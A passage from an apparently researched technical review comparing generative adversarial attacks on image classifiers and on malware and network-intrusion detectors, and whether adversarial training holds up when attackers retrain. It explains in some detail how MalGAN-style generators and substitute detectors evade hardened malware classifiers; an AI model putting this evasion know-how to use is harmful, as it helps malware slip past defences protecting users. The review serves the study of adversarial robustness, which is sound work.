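| | PGD | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
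| CIFAR-10, ResNet | FGSM | 13.1% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| | Ensemble | 10.0% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | FGSM | 5.0% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| | Ensemble | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| | PGD | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasised that AdvGAN did better than the other attacks, which is true in 14 of the 15 rows. But it succeeded far less often than on undefended networks. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists AdvGAN's success rates on undefended versions of four of these networks as between 94.7% and 99.3%. After adversarial training, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

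Attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are oddly highest against PGD training, which should be the strongest of the three defences. All three attacks show the same jump, including FGSM, which uses no generator, so generators probably aren't the cause. PGD training usually lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. For example, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%. If the success rates include images that the PGD-trained network would have misclassified without an attack, that would account for much of the jump.

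Xiao and colleagues also trained generators on distilled copies of undefended black-box networks and tested them on adversarially trained versions of those networks. For MNIST network B, these generators succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of images, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for generators trained directly on the original network. Perhaps the generators with direct access relied on peculiarities of the original weights that adversarial training changed. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, the black-box generators succeeded slightly less often than the direct ones, on 12.5% to 24.3% of images.

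Bai and colleagues ran a similar test with AI-GAN, a generator that takes the target class as an input and can therefore attack any class without retraining. It succeeded on 95% to 99% of images against undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on 9.6% to 23.9% against hardened ones. They, too, assumed the attacker didn't know about the defence. In their tests, AdvGAN succeeded on only 9.0% to 10.2% of images against hardened CIFAR-10 networks, well below the rates Xiao and colleagues reported. Each group hardened its own networks, and the same attack's success evidently depends a good deal on how that was done.

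These experiments show that a fixed attacker loses most of its strength when the defender hardens the classifier, but nobody retrained the generators.

### AdvGAN trained on a hardened network

Xiao and colleagues did train AdvGAN directly on one hardened classifier, the public MNIST network that Mądry's group had released. They compared the accuracy it kept under several white-box attacks, all with a limit of 0.3:

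| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% |
| PGD | 93.66% |
| Optimisation | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% |

The figures for FGSM and PGD are for the ordinary loss. The margin loss made both attacks slightly weaker.

AdvGAN caused errors on at most 11.07% of the digits, even though its generator was trained with full access to the hardened network's weights. On undefended MNIST networks it had succeeded about 98% of the time at a harder task, because it had to cause one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. This is the best single MNIST result supporting the view that adversarial training weakens generators.

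The PGD attack in the same table was probably a light one, since its result is close to what Mądry and colleagues got on a similar network with 40 steps and a single start. That would explain why a generator trained with gradients left almost five points less accuracy than PGD, a result that seems to count against their conjecture. Restarts make PGD stronger. On the leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' challenge, 100 steps of PGD left the network with initially secret weights at 92.52% accuracy with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best attack submitted in later years left 88.00%. A thorough PGD attack and AdvGAN clearly leave similar accuracy, though a one-point difference between the public and secret networks means little because their weights differ.

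On MNIST, AdvGAN found about as many errors as the strongest per-image attacks did on networks of the same kind. Few others seem to exist within the perturbation limit, which would explain the generator's low success rate.

### Four generators and three classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a harder test of the argument because its hardened classifiers still make many errors on images changed within the limit. Wang and Yu trained generators against three versions of a small ResNet: one undefended, one hardened with PGD, and one hardened with their own method. They allowed changes of up to 8/256 per pixel, close to the usual limit.

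Their defence replaces PGD with a generator. The classifier $f_\theta$ and the generator $G_\phi$ train together from random starting weights on the game

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1, so that clean and perturbed images count equally. There is no separate discriminator to judge realism, because the classifier itself takes the discriminator's place. A $\tanh$ in the generator's last layer keeps every change within the limit. Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator, so they gave the generator five gradient steps for each step of the classifier. They also penalised changes to the classifier that would give the generator a steep gradient to climb, since these made training zigzag.

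After hardening each classifier, they froze it and trained four new generators against it. Two were autoencoders, which compress the image and expand the result into a perturbation. One was narrow, with 8 filters in its first layer, and the other was wide, with 64. The third generator took only random noise as input. The fourth took only the image's true label, so after training it produced only ten fixed patterns, one for each class. The table gives the accuracy each classifier kept, with FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack for comparison.

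| Attack | Undefended | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 75.30% | 91.08% |
| Narrow autoencoder | 31.07% | 72.74% | 74.66% |
| Wide autoencoder | 6.08% | 71.26% | 53.68% |
| Noise generator | 45.27% | 74.13% | 85.91% |
| Label generator | 11.17% | 70.15% | 81.46% |
| FGSM | 57.31% | 47.63% | 72.81% |
| PGD | 1.32% | 41.16% | 44.28% |

The wide autoencoder was nearly as damaging as PGD against the undefended classifier. But the best generator removed only about 5 points of accuracy from the PGD-hardened classifier, while PGD removed 34. Wang and Yu concluded that the network was so robust that none of the generators could learn much from it. The generators had trained on the hardened weights for 200,000 steps, so a lack of access to the defended model can't explain their failure.

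Wang and Yu also tested generators trained on the undefended classifier, without retraining them, against a second PGD-hardened network. These generators lowered that network's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, from 75.7% to 74.6%. By this rough comparison, retraining made the attack more than four times as damaging, but it remained weak.

The classifier that had trained against a generator did much worse. A newly trained wide autoencoder cut its accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%, a drop of 37 points, compared with 47 for PGD. The classifier had already trained against an attacker of the same kind, since Wang and Yu's default generator for the defence has the same design as this autoencoder. Fixed generators from the undefended network had lowered the accuracy of a second classifier of this type by less than 7 points.

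The two hardened classifiers had similar accuracy under PGD, 41% and 44%, but a generator could exploit most of the errors in one and few of those in the other. The claim that adversarial training weakens generators therefore has good support for training with PGD, but much less for training with a generator. One possible reason is that PGD looks for errors separately in each image, while a generator makes related changes to many images, so a classifier trained against one generator can keep errors that a different generator can learn to exploit.

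PGD training made the classifier more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean images. It misclassified about a quarter of them, compared with 9% for the other two classifiers. The network was also small. When Wang and Yu made it ten times wider, PGD training gave 83.5% accuracy on clean images and 60.2% under PGD attack, but they ran their generator attacks only on the small version.

Two further details suggest that the generators could have done better. First, FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, cut the PGD-hardened classifier's accuracy by 28 points, to 47.63%. A one-step attack could therefore cause many errors, but the generators failed to predict that step from the image. This fits the linear example, in which a hardened classifier leaves little room for wrong signs. Second, the label generator, which had only ten fixed patterns, did slightly better than the wide autoencoder,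 which saw the image. As with Poursaeed and colleagues' generators on VGG-16, training probably stopped short of the best attack the autoencoder could have produced. The 5-point fall is what these four generators achieved, and a better one might achieve more.

### Tests on newer classifiers

Adversarially trained classifiers have improved a great deal since 2019, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the strongest. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a perturbation-limited generator directly against one of the leaderboard's top models. The closest tests use generators trained against other networks.

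*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested the TREMBA attack on ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations limited to 4/255. TREMBA trains a generator on several undefended networks, then queries the target and uses its outputs to search among the perturbations the generator can produce. It changed 89.6% of an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions, but only 3.6% of an adversarially trained one's. On four of the strongest models from RobustBench, its success rate was between 1.1% and 1.5%.

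These models still had many errors that a better attack could find. AutoAttack, which can use the target's gradients, succeeded on 43.8% of images for the hardened ResNet-50 and on 26% to 28% for the four stronger models. Even the Square attack, which has no generator and relies only on queries, reached 16.1% on the hardened ResNet-50. TREMBA's low rate therefore reflects the limits of what a generator can carry over from undefended networks more than the number of errors that remain. When Djilani and colleagues trained the attacks on hardened networks instead, success rates against hardened targets rose by about 6 percentage points on average across all the attacks they tested, but stayed far below the rates on undefended networks.

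When Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 16/255, four times the original value, TREMBA succeeded on more than 20% of images against the hardened ResNet-50. Adversarial training offers much less protection beyond the limit the defender trained for, and the ceiling on the generator's success doesn't apply to attackers who ignore that limit.

Other recent comparisons show the same drop but are harder to interpret. In *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), AdvGAN trained on an undefended Inception-v3 fooled four other undefended ImageNet networks 66% to 83% of the time at the largest of three perturbation sizes. It fooled three networks with ensemble adversarial training, a weaker defence than PGD training, 27% to 63% of the time.

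Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared seven generative attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Under one of them, LTP, an undefended ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of images and a hardened network misclassified 41.1%. The seven attacks scored between 38.4% and 45.7% on the hardened network, while plain FGSM, which uses no generator, scored 40.0%. These rates include any images the network would have misclassified without an attack, so the generators may have added very little to its ordinary errors. Another attack without a generator, which first fine-tunes the network it attacks so that the network's gradients better match the data, reached 70.8% on the same hardened network. At this limit, the hardened network could be made to misclassify many more images than it did under any of the seven generative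 attacks.

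## The case that a retrained generator recovers its strength

PGD training makes new adversarial examples against the classifier's current weights at every step. Many defenders take the simpler approach of collecting adversarial examples that an attacker has already made, labelling them correctly and training the classifier on them. The classifier learns to recognise that attack, but the attacker can then retrain the generator on the updated classifier, and the defender has no examples of what the retrained generator will produce.

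Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, argued that a retrained generator recovers its strength against a retrained malware detector. A classifier works well on inputs that resemble its training data. The generator's weights determine what the adversarial examples look like, so an attacker can change the weights to produce examples unlike that data. The attacker is also faster, needing only a copy of the updated detector and a short training run, while an antivirus company has to collect new malware, label it, retrain its detector and release an update as the malware spreads.

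### MalGAN

Hu and Tan described each program by 160 binary features, one for each of 160 system functions that it might call. MalGAN's generator receives this list for a malicious program, together with ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker adds the feature to the program. The generator can't remove features, because a program that no longer calls the function for writing files, for example, may stop working. If $m$ is the original list and $o'$ the rounded output, the altered program is

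$$m' = m \lor o',$$

where $\lor$ means that a feature is present if it appears in either list. Rounding blocks gradients, so during training Hu and Tan replaced this rule with the larger of $m$ and the unrounded output. Gradients then reach the generator only through the features that the program lacks.

The attacker also needs a detector that supplies gradients. MalGAN treats the real detector as a black box, which may be a random forest, a set of voting decision trees whose combined output changes in jumps. As in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, the attacker therefore trains a local copy, the substitute detector, to match the labels the real detector gives to the generator's latest output and to some harmless programs. The attacker then trains the generator to lower the probability of malware that the substitute assigns to its output. The substitute replaces a GAN's discriminator, and no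 network checks whether the altered program looks realistic.

Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. A random forest detected 95.4% of the unaltered malware in the test set but only 0.2% after MalGAN had altered it. They also tried an attack that adds one feature at a time, following the gradients of a substitute detector trained once on unaltered programs, and the forest still detected 91% of the malware. Updating the substitute on the latest adversarial examples evidently mattered, but when they did this for the one-feature-at-a-time attack, it helped only on the programs used for training.

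They then retrained the forest on MalGAN's output, and it detected 100% of the adversarial examples in both the training and test sets. When they retrained MalGAN against the new forest, detection fell to 0%. They alternated the two steps ten times and got the same result every time. MalGAN had originally needed about 40 epochs (passes through the training data) to bring detection close to zero, but retraining took at most one.

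The retrained forest detected 100% of MalGAN's output, while the original forest had missed nearly 5% of ordinary malware. This suggests that the altered programs shared some conspicuous pattern, such as the same few added features. A forest can learn a pattern like that without learning much about malware in general, and the generator can then evade detection by switching to another one.

### The same test on five detectors

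*Mal-D2GAN* (Thanh, Duy and Thu, 2025) repeated the test with 20,000 programs and five types of detector. Its attack adds to MalGAN a second detector that learns to distinguish the generator's output from harmless programs, much like the discriminator in an ordinary GAN. The paper compares this attack with MalGAN and with the attack from *Mal-LSGAN* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2021), which replaces MalGAN's logarithmic loss with a squared error and uses different activation functions.

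After hardening, every detector found 100% of the old adversarial examples. Thanh and colleagues then retrained each attack. In the table, the first figure is the share of altered test malware that the original detector found, and the second is the share that the hardened detector found after the attacker retrained. AdaBoost and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees, while the nearest-neighbour detector labels a program according to the most similar programs in its training data.

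| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.4% → 0.3% | 20.6% → 100% | 31.8% → 17.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.1% → 0.9% | 1.2% → 20.1% | 6.3% → 36.9% |
| AdaBoost | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.0% → 14.4% | 15.9% → 20.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.2% → 0.0% | 14.1% → 100% | 51.3% → 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.2% → 14.7% | 1.0% → 11.1% | 61.3% → 87.3% |

Mal-D2GAN regained nearly all its strength against four detectors and most of it against the fifth. MalGAN did far worse than in Hu and Tan's experiment, and the hardened detectors still caught 17% to 87% of its output.

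Most of that disagreement existed before any hardening. Hu and Tan's random forest detected 0.2% of MalGAN's output, whereas Thanh and colleagues' detected 31.8%. Thanh and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, half as many as Hu and Tan had needed to reach near-zero detection, and used a ninth as many programs. Hu and Tan also picked the epoch with the lowest detection rate on a separate validation set and tested the generator from that epoch. In *LSGAN-AT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran a version of MalGAN against seven unhardened detectors, which detected between 10% and 74% of its output. Thanh's and Wang's groups were both using MalGAN as a baseline for their own attacks and had little reason to tune it.

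The MalGAN rerun supports recovery better than the second figures alone suggest, because MalGAN was weak to begin with. Retrained MalGAN evaded the hardened random forest and gradient boosting detectors more often than it had evaded the originals, and it came within 5 percentage points of its earlier result on AdaBoost. Its evasion rate clearly fell only against the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour detector.

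Mal-LSGAN's two complete failures are harder to explain. It had evaded both original detectors about 80% of the time or more, so it was not simply a weak attack. Perhaps the generator never began to improve during retraining. If the substitute gives an altered program a probability $D$ of being malware, the generator's squared-error loss is $\frac{1}{2}D^2$, and its gradient with respect to the substitute's score (before conversion to a probability) is $D^2(1-D)$. This is 0.125 when $D$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $D$ is 0.999. If a hardened detector flags everything, the substitute trained on its labels becomes nearly certain that every altered program is malware, and the generator gets almost no gradient. Thanh and colleagues allowed only five epochs for retraining, which may be too few for the generator to recover. Mal-D2GAN uses the same kind of loss, but its second detector may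 have supplied a usable gradient when the substitute did not.

The 100% figures also don't show that those two detectors were robust. Each detector appears to have trained on the output of the attack it later faced, so Mal-D2GAN evaded a different forest from the one that stopped Mal-LSGAN. Running Mal-D2GAN against the forest that stopped Mal-LSGAN would show whether that forest was strong or Mal-LSGAN's retraining had failed.

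In *AAGAN*, Trung, Khoa and colleagues (2024) attacked Android malware detectors by altering features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. The attack changed the verdicts of leading detectors in 99% of cases. They then repeatedly retrained their detector on newly generated examples, and after five rounds AAGAN still evaded it 89% of the time. The description doesn't make clear whether they also retrained the generator after each update. If they did not, the result would be worse for the defender, because the detector would have failed against an attack that hadn't adapted to it. Thanh and colleagues also quote the 89% figure, but mistakenly cite a general survey of GANs for it.

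### Universal perturbations on images

Malware features are either present or absent, and none of these attacks had a stated limit on how many the generator could add. Image experiments with a perturbation limit therefore better match the argument that adversarial training weakens generators. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) ran one on ImageNet in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*. Their generator turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

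The attacker in this experiment has the classifier's weights but no real images. Mopuri and colleagues made substitutes, called class impressions, by adjusting the pixels of random noise until the classifier assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence. They made ten for each of the 1,000 classes and trained the generator to change the classifier's predictions on them. Another loss term encouraged varied perturbations.

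The generator's perturbations changed 75.28% of the classifier's predictions on real test images. The classifier was apparently GoogLeNet, since the paper reports exactly this rate for GoogLeNet elsewhere. Random noise of the same size changed only 10.3% of GoogLeNet's predictions. Mopuri and colleagues then trained the classifier for two epochs on an equal mix of clean images and images perturbed by the generator, and the original generator's success rate fell to 62.51%. When they retrained the generator against the updated classifier, the rate rose to 68.72%. Further rounds did not make the classifier much more robust.

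The retrained generator regained 6.2 of the 12.8 percentage points it had lost, or about half. It finished with 91% of its original success rate, mostly because the hardening had achieved so little. Although the classifier had trained on this generator's output, the generator still changed nearly two thirds of the classifier's predictions. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, however, fixed AdvGAN attackers succeeded on fewer than 30% of images after hardening. Two epochs may have been too few, or the generator may have produced too many different patterns for the classifier to learn.

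Hayes and Danezis ran a cleaner test on CIFAR-10 with their own generator of universal perturbations. They trained it against a VGG-19 network, retrained the network on the resulting examples, and repeated this for 20 rounds. They reasoned that if adversarial training were a real defence, the error rate under attack should move towards zero. After each update, the network correctly classified nearly all the examples it had just trained on, but the retrained generator lost only 25% of its success between the first round and the last. A quarter less than the 67% error rate it caused on an undefended VGG-19 is still about 50%.

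This is the best evidence on images for the view that retraining restores a generator's strength. The perturbation limit still applied, the old examples stopped working, and new ones of the same kind worked nearly as well as the old ones had. However, the defender again trained only on examples from one generator.

### Stored examples and worst cases

In these experiments, the defender solved a much easier problem than the min-max problem behind PGD training. Let $G_{\phi_0}$ be the old generator, with weights $\phi_0$ that no longer change. Training on its stored output means solving

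$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L\big(\theta, x_i + G_{\phi_0}(x_i), y_i\big) \Big].$$

The loss for each image depends on the original and one altered version (or a few, if the generator also takes random numbers), not on the worst allowed version. A classifier can reach zero loss on the stored examples and still misclassify every other altered version.

An invented malware detector illustrates the difference. It adds up the weights of the features present in a program and flags the program if the total is above zero. One malicious program scores 3. It lacks two features, A and B, that are common in harmless software and have weights of −4 each. The generator adds A, the score falls to −1, and the detector misses the program. The defender collects many such examples and retrains the detector, which raises the weight of A to +1. The old examples now score 4, so the detector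 flags all of them. But the weight of B is still −4, so a retrained generator can add B instead and bring the score back to −1.

To harden the detector against the worst case, the defender has to consider every possible addition at once. With $w_j$ as the weight of feature $j$ and $s$ as the total score,

$$s(m') \;\ge\; s(m) - \sum_{j:\, m_j = 0} \max(0, -w_j).$$

The sum covers the features the program lacks, and only those with negative weights can help the attacker. With A and B at −4, the lowest possible score is −5. If the defender changes both weights to −1, the lowest possible score rises to 1, so no generator can hide this program by adding A, B or both. The change also makes the detector less accurate on ordinary software. A harmless program that contains A and scores 2 on its other features used to total −2 and pass, but now totals 1 and gets flagged.

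MalGAN's generator can add any number of features to a program. If a program uses 40 of the 160 functions, the generator can add any combination of the other 120, which makes $2^{120}$ possible versions, and no defender can collect more than a tiny fraction of them. A defender could still block this evasion with a detector that has no negative weights, since adding features can't lower its score, but that detector would have to ignore all evidence that a program is harmless. A cap on additions wouldn't necessarily stop the initial attack either. Thanh and colleagues describe a 2019 Android attack that limited the number of changes and still succeeded up to 99% of the time.

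Work on universal perturbations supports the distinction between stored examples and worst cases. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that a model trained on fixed perturbations should be expected to resist only those. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) instead updates the perturbation and the network together, then attacks the hardened CIFAR-10 networks with new universal perturbations made specifically for them. Retraining the attack restored its strength only where the hardening had been weak. Networks trained with PGD, or with universal perturbations updated by the sign of the gradient, resisted the new attacks, while those trained with FGSM or with a weaker way of updating the universal perturbation were relatively vulnerable.

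*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* also observes that, after adversarial training, the universal perturbations that still fool a network become clearly visible and show patterns from the scene the attacker wants the network to see. An attacker who must keep the change inconspicuous could not use them.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) also applies worst-case training to malware detectors, using several search methods to find damaging changes to binary features. Among altered malware samples, those made with the search method a detector had trained with evaded it least often. A generator might exploit this weakness to other methods, but the paper's tests did not include one that had retrained on the detectors.

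*LSGAN-AT* reports results that seem to count against worst-case training, but the researchers kept the default settings of TRADES and PGD, two methods developed for images. Wang, Chang and colleagues hardened one neural-network detector on their own generator's output, a second on MalGAN's output and a third with TRADES, a defence that searches for damaging perturbations during training. The detectors recognised 52.2%, 51.5% and 51.9% of MalGAN's examples respectively, so TRADES did no better than training on stored examples. However, the PGD attack, for instance, limited changes to 0.3, while adding a feature changes a value from 0 to 1, so training within that limit does not prepare a detector for MalGAN's attack.

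The second detector missed almost half of MalGAN's examples in the test, even though it had been trained on MalGAN's output. Hu and Tan's forest detected all of them. So even an old attack can still work against a detector trained on stored examples of it, depending on the detector and on how well those examples represent the attack.

### An intrusion-detection study with fixed attacks

A large drop in attack success after adversarial training counts against the case for recovery only if the attacker had a chance to adapt. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested 15 models that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. Adversarial training reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 0.56 to 0.25, where success means that a model labels malicious traffic as normal. Combining adversarially trained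 models reduced it to 0.03.

Alatawi made all the adversarial examples against one undefended neural network and tested them on the other models. Alatawi trained the hardened models on about 821,000 of these examples, labelled as a separate "adversarial" class, and tested them on another 205,000 from the same eight attacks. The study does not report any new attacks generated against the hardened models, and none of the eight used a GAN. The results therefore describe a fixed attacker, and Alatawi limits the conclusions to this setting.

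In Alatawi's study, a separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced an example, and it was almost perfect for PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and ZOO. Each attack evidently leaves its own pattern. A model trained to spot adversarial traffic can score well by learning these patterns, as Hu and Tan's forest probably did with MalGAN's output. An attacker who retrains against such a model could then learn to avoid the patterns.

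Adversarial training also helped more against some attacks than others. It reduced the success rate to 0.05 for PGD and 0.03 for FGSM. Even without retraining, ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, still had a success rate of 0.44, and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a rate of 0.39.

### Separating poor hardening from real recovery

Three success rates show how much a generator recovers. Let $a_0$ be its success against the original classifier, $a_1$ the success of the same generator after hardening, and $a_2$ its success after retraining. The recovered share is

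$$R = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1}.$$

For Hu and Tan's random forest, $R$ is 100%. It is about 75% for Hayes and Danezis, assuming the old examples had stopped working entirely, and 49% for Mopuri and colleagues. In Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 experiments, with attack success measured as lost accuracy, $R$ is roughly 5% against PGD training and roughly 40% against training with a generator. These two figures are approximate because Wang and Yu tested the fixed generators on a second copy of each hardened classifier, but the difference is large.

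A high value of $R$ could mean either that the generator is strong or that the hardening was poor. To find out which, a researcher could harden separate copies of one classifier on the stored output of one generator, on stored output from many generators, and on worst cases found afresh at every step. The copies should get the same amount of training, and the old generator should fail against all of them before the test continues. Mopuri and colleagues' classifier would have failed that check. The researcher would then train new generators against each copy, from several starting points, until their success rates stopped rising.

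Each copy should also be tested with a thorough attack on each input separately, such as PGD with many restarts. If both the new generators and PGD succeed, the hardening left errors that any good attack could find. This fits Wang and Yu's generator-trained classifier, which lost a lot of accuracy to both. If the generators succeed where thorough PGD fails, they have a strength of their own, and Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that robustness to PGD covers all gradient-based attacks is wrong.

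For malware, the thorough attack would search over the features that the attacker may add, limit how many are added, and check that the altered program still runs. Hu and Tan attacked the hardened forest only with MalGAN, so their result doesn't show whether such a search would have evaded it just as easily.

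## Whether the attacker must stay close to a real image

The upper bound on a generator's success holds only within the perturbation limit. A generator that draws a new digit from scratch doesn't have to stay close to any real image, so we can infer little about its success from either the bound or PGD training. The two views of adversarial training differ most on this kind of attack. Those who think adversarial training weakens generators can argue that an attacker without a limit poses a different problem, while those who think a retrained generator recovers can argue that real attackers have no reason to respect a limit. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on an existing sign, but could also manufacture a new one with a different font or size that drivers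 would still recognise.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that PGD training covers only small regions around real images, and that its objective does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes outside those regions.

### Labels that nobody has certified

Song and colleagues defined unrestricted adversarial examples as the set

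$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, $o(x)$ is the label people would give, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people. Ordinary adversarial examples also belong to this set, since the definition has no distance requirement.

A slightly altered image can keep the label of its original, but an image generated from scratch has no original, which makes $o(x)$ difficult to determine. The attacker usually gives the generator random noise and an intended label $y$, and hopes that the resulting image shows $y$. If the generator produces an 8 when given the label 3, and the classifier labels the image 8, an automatic count records a successful attack even though the classifier is right.

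The share of generated images that are confirmed adversarial examples is $r \times v$, where $r$ is the share of generated images to which the classifier gives a label other than the intended one, and $v$ is the share of those images in which people still see the intended label. If $r$ is 90% and $v$ is 80%, the result is 72%. Papers on unrestricted attacks use "success rate" sometimes for $r$ and sometimes for $v$.

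### Searching a fixed generator

Song and colleagues first trained a GAN that draws images of a requested class, then left its weights alone and searched for noise inputs whose images fool the classifier. For an intended label $y$ and a target $t$, the search minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid G(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - b, \, 0\right) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid G(z,y)).$$

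The first term raises the classifier's score for the target class. The second keeps the noise $z$, which has $m$ components, within about $b$ of a random starting point $z^0$, because otherwise the search might return the same image every time. The third pushes the search toward images that $c$, a second classifier used in the GAN's training, labels $y$. This second classifier stands in for a human judge, but it can also misclassify images.

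Five paid workers therefore labeled each resulting image. Each worker chose a digit, or "N/A" if the image didn't look like a legitimate digit, and the majority choice became the label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

The attack worked on two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that, for most images, no perturbation within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer. For the stronger one, built by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, the proof implies that attacks with a limit of 0.1 can succeed on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 images per digit that this classifier got wrong, and the workers confirmed the intended label for 88.8% of them. Against the MNIST network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained with PGD, the workers confirmed the label for 85.2%, while the best published PGD attack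 had succeeded on 10.4% of images.

These comparisons are indirect because the 88.8% and 85.2% are values of $v$, the share of already misclassified images with a valid label, whereas the PGD figure is a share of all attacked images. The values still show that both networks misclassify thousands of legible digits. The proof for Wong and Kolter's classifier remains correct because it does not cover such images.

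Workers confirmed only 57.3% of the images meant to be 1s that fooled Wong and Kolter's classifier, compared with 81% or more for every other digit. There are few ways to draw a vertical stroke, so an image that the classifier doesn't label as a 1 probably often looks wrong to people too.

An attacker could raise the perturbation limit instead of using a GAN. Song and colleagues raised PGD's limit to 0.31 and 0.2 for the two certified classifiers, where it succeeded about as often as the GAN. People shown an altered image beside a real one picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN's images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The GAN's digits looked more natural, but people could still usually spot them.

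### Fine-tuning the generator on the classifier

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) changed the generator's weights instead of searching its inputs. Their generator also produces a digit from noise and an intended label $y$. For an untargeted attack, the attack loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is the margin between the classifier's score for the intended digit and its highest score for any other digit. They also kept the GAN's ordinary loss, $\ell_{\text{ord}}$, which rewards images that look real and show the intended digit.

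Adding the two losses together severely impaired training. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients when the generator started from random weights. The gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so any step that made the images more adversarial made them less realistic. The conflict was much milder when they first trained an ordinary GAN and then introduced the attack, presumably because realistic adversarial images lie close to realistic ordinary ones.

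They also replaced the sum with a product:

$$\ell_{\text{finetune}} = s(\ell_{\text{ord}}) \cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}} - \kappa), \qquad s(\ell) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{\ell} & \text{if } \ell \le 0, \\ 2 + \ell & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ has a slope of 1 while a loss is positive and flattens once it becomes negative. With $\kappa$ set to zero, as in their experiments, the slope is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, for an image that the classifier already gets wrong by a margin of 3, so training does little to make the error larger. A drawback of the product is that it multiplies the gradient of the attack loss by $s(\ell_{\text{ord}})$, which gives the attack more influence on images that look less real.

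During fine-tuning, the share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic, and their true labels might have changed. Dunn and colleagues therefore introduced an attack rate $\mu$, the probability that a training step uses the fine-tuning loss instead of the ordinary GAN loss. Raising $\mu$ produces more errors but less realistic digits. They set it to 0.1 for the images that people later labelled, so about nine in ten steps served only to restore realism.

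They too attacked Wong and Kolter's certified classifier. They generated digits, kept those that fooled the classifier, and asked workers to label them. In the untargeted attack, the workers' label matched the intended digit 80% of the time, compared with 90% against an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The robust classifier made the attack harder, since the share of failed digits among the apparent successes doubled from 10% to 20%, but most of the apparent successes were still genuine classifier errors.

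The 80%, like the figure from Song and colleagues, is a value of $v$. Dunn and colleagues describe it as the success rate of their attack, but it doesn't account for how many digits the generator had to produce to get each misclassified one. Some combinations were evidently hard, since in 100 seconds of generation they found no digit intended as a 0 that the classifier labeled as a 1.

Fine-tuning the GAN made it fool the certified classifier far more often, and the images that fooled the classifier were more likely to show the intended digit. Without fine-tuning, only 66% of those images did, and many were probably just badly drawn.

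The digits were also far outside any usual perturbation limit. Dunn and colleagues picked ten that looked similar to the training data and searched the whole training set for the closest match to each. The smallest $L_\infty$ distance was 0.838, more than eight times the limit that the certificate covers. The workers found the images legible but imperfect. When asked to pick out the one generated digit among ten, they failed 50% of the time, whereas random guessing would fail 90% of the time.

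### Thirty rounds of retraining

Dunn and colleagues then let the defender respond. The classifier had the architecture that Mądry's group used for MNIST. In each round, they reset the generator to its original pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They then added 80,000 of the generator's images to the training data and trained the classifier on all of the data until its accuracy was almost 100%.

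In each of the first few rounds, the generator ended up fooling the classifier with over 80% of its images. The result was much the same after 30 rounds and about 2.4 million added images. Every round started from the same pretrained generator, so its success didn't depend on skill built up over earlier rounds. Each time, 5,000 steps were enough to find errors that the pool didn't cover.

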